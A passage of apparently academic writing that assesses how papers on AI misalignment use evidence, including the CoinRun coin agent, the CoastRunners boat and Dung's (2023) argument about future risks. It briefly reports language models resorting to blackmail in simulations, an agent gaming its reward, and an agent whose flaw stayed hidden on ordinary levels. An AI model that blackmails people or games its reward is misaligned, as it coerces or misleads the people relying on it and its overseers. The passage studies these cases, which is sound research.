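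Pierucci and colleagues' case for outside governance could hold without the coin agent, because they have other evidence, including simulations in which language models resorted to blackmail. They also cite a review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems, though they think this is probably because the systems are not yet sophisticated enough.

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Dung (2023) argues from present systems to future risks without relying on CoinRun. His main examples are ChatGPT's false and offensive answers and the CoastRunners boat. He cites Langosco and colleagues only on how hard it is to specify a suitable reward, which was not the problem in their games.

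Dung concludes from his two cases that misalignment is hard to predict and hard to remedy, and that it tends to make a system less useful, which gives developers less reason to deploy it. The coin agent fits these conclusions poorly. The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew what to vary, and the agent was fully useful on ordinary levels. Dung notes that it was trivial to see that the boat was not trying to win the race, but a developer who watched the coin agent on ordinary levels would have seen nothing wrong and would have had no commercial reason to keep looking.
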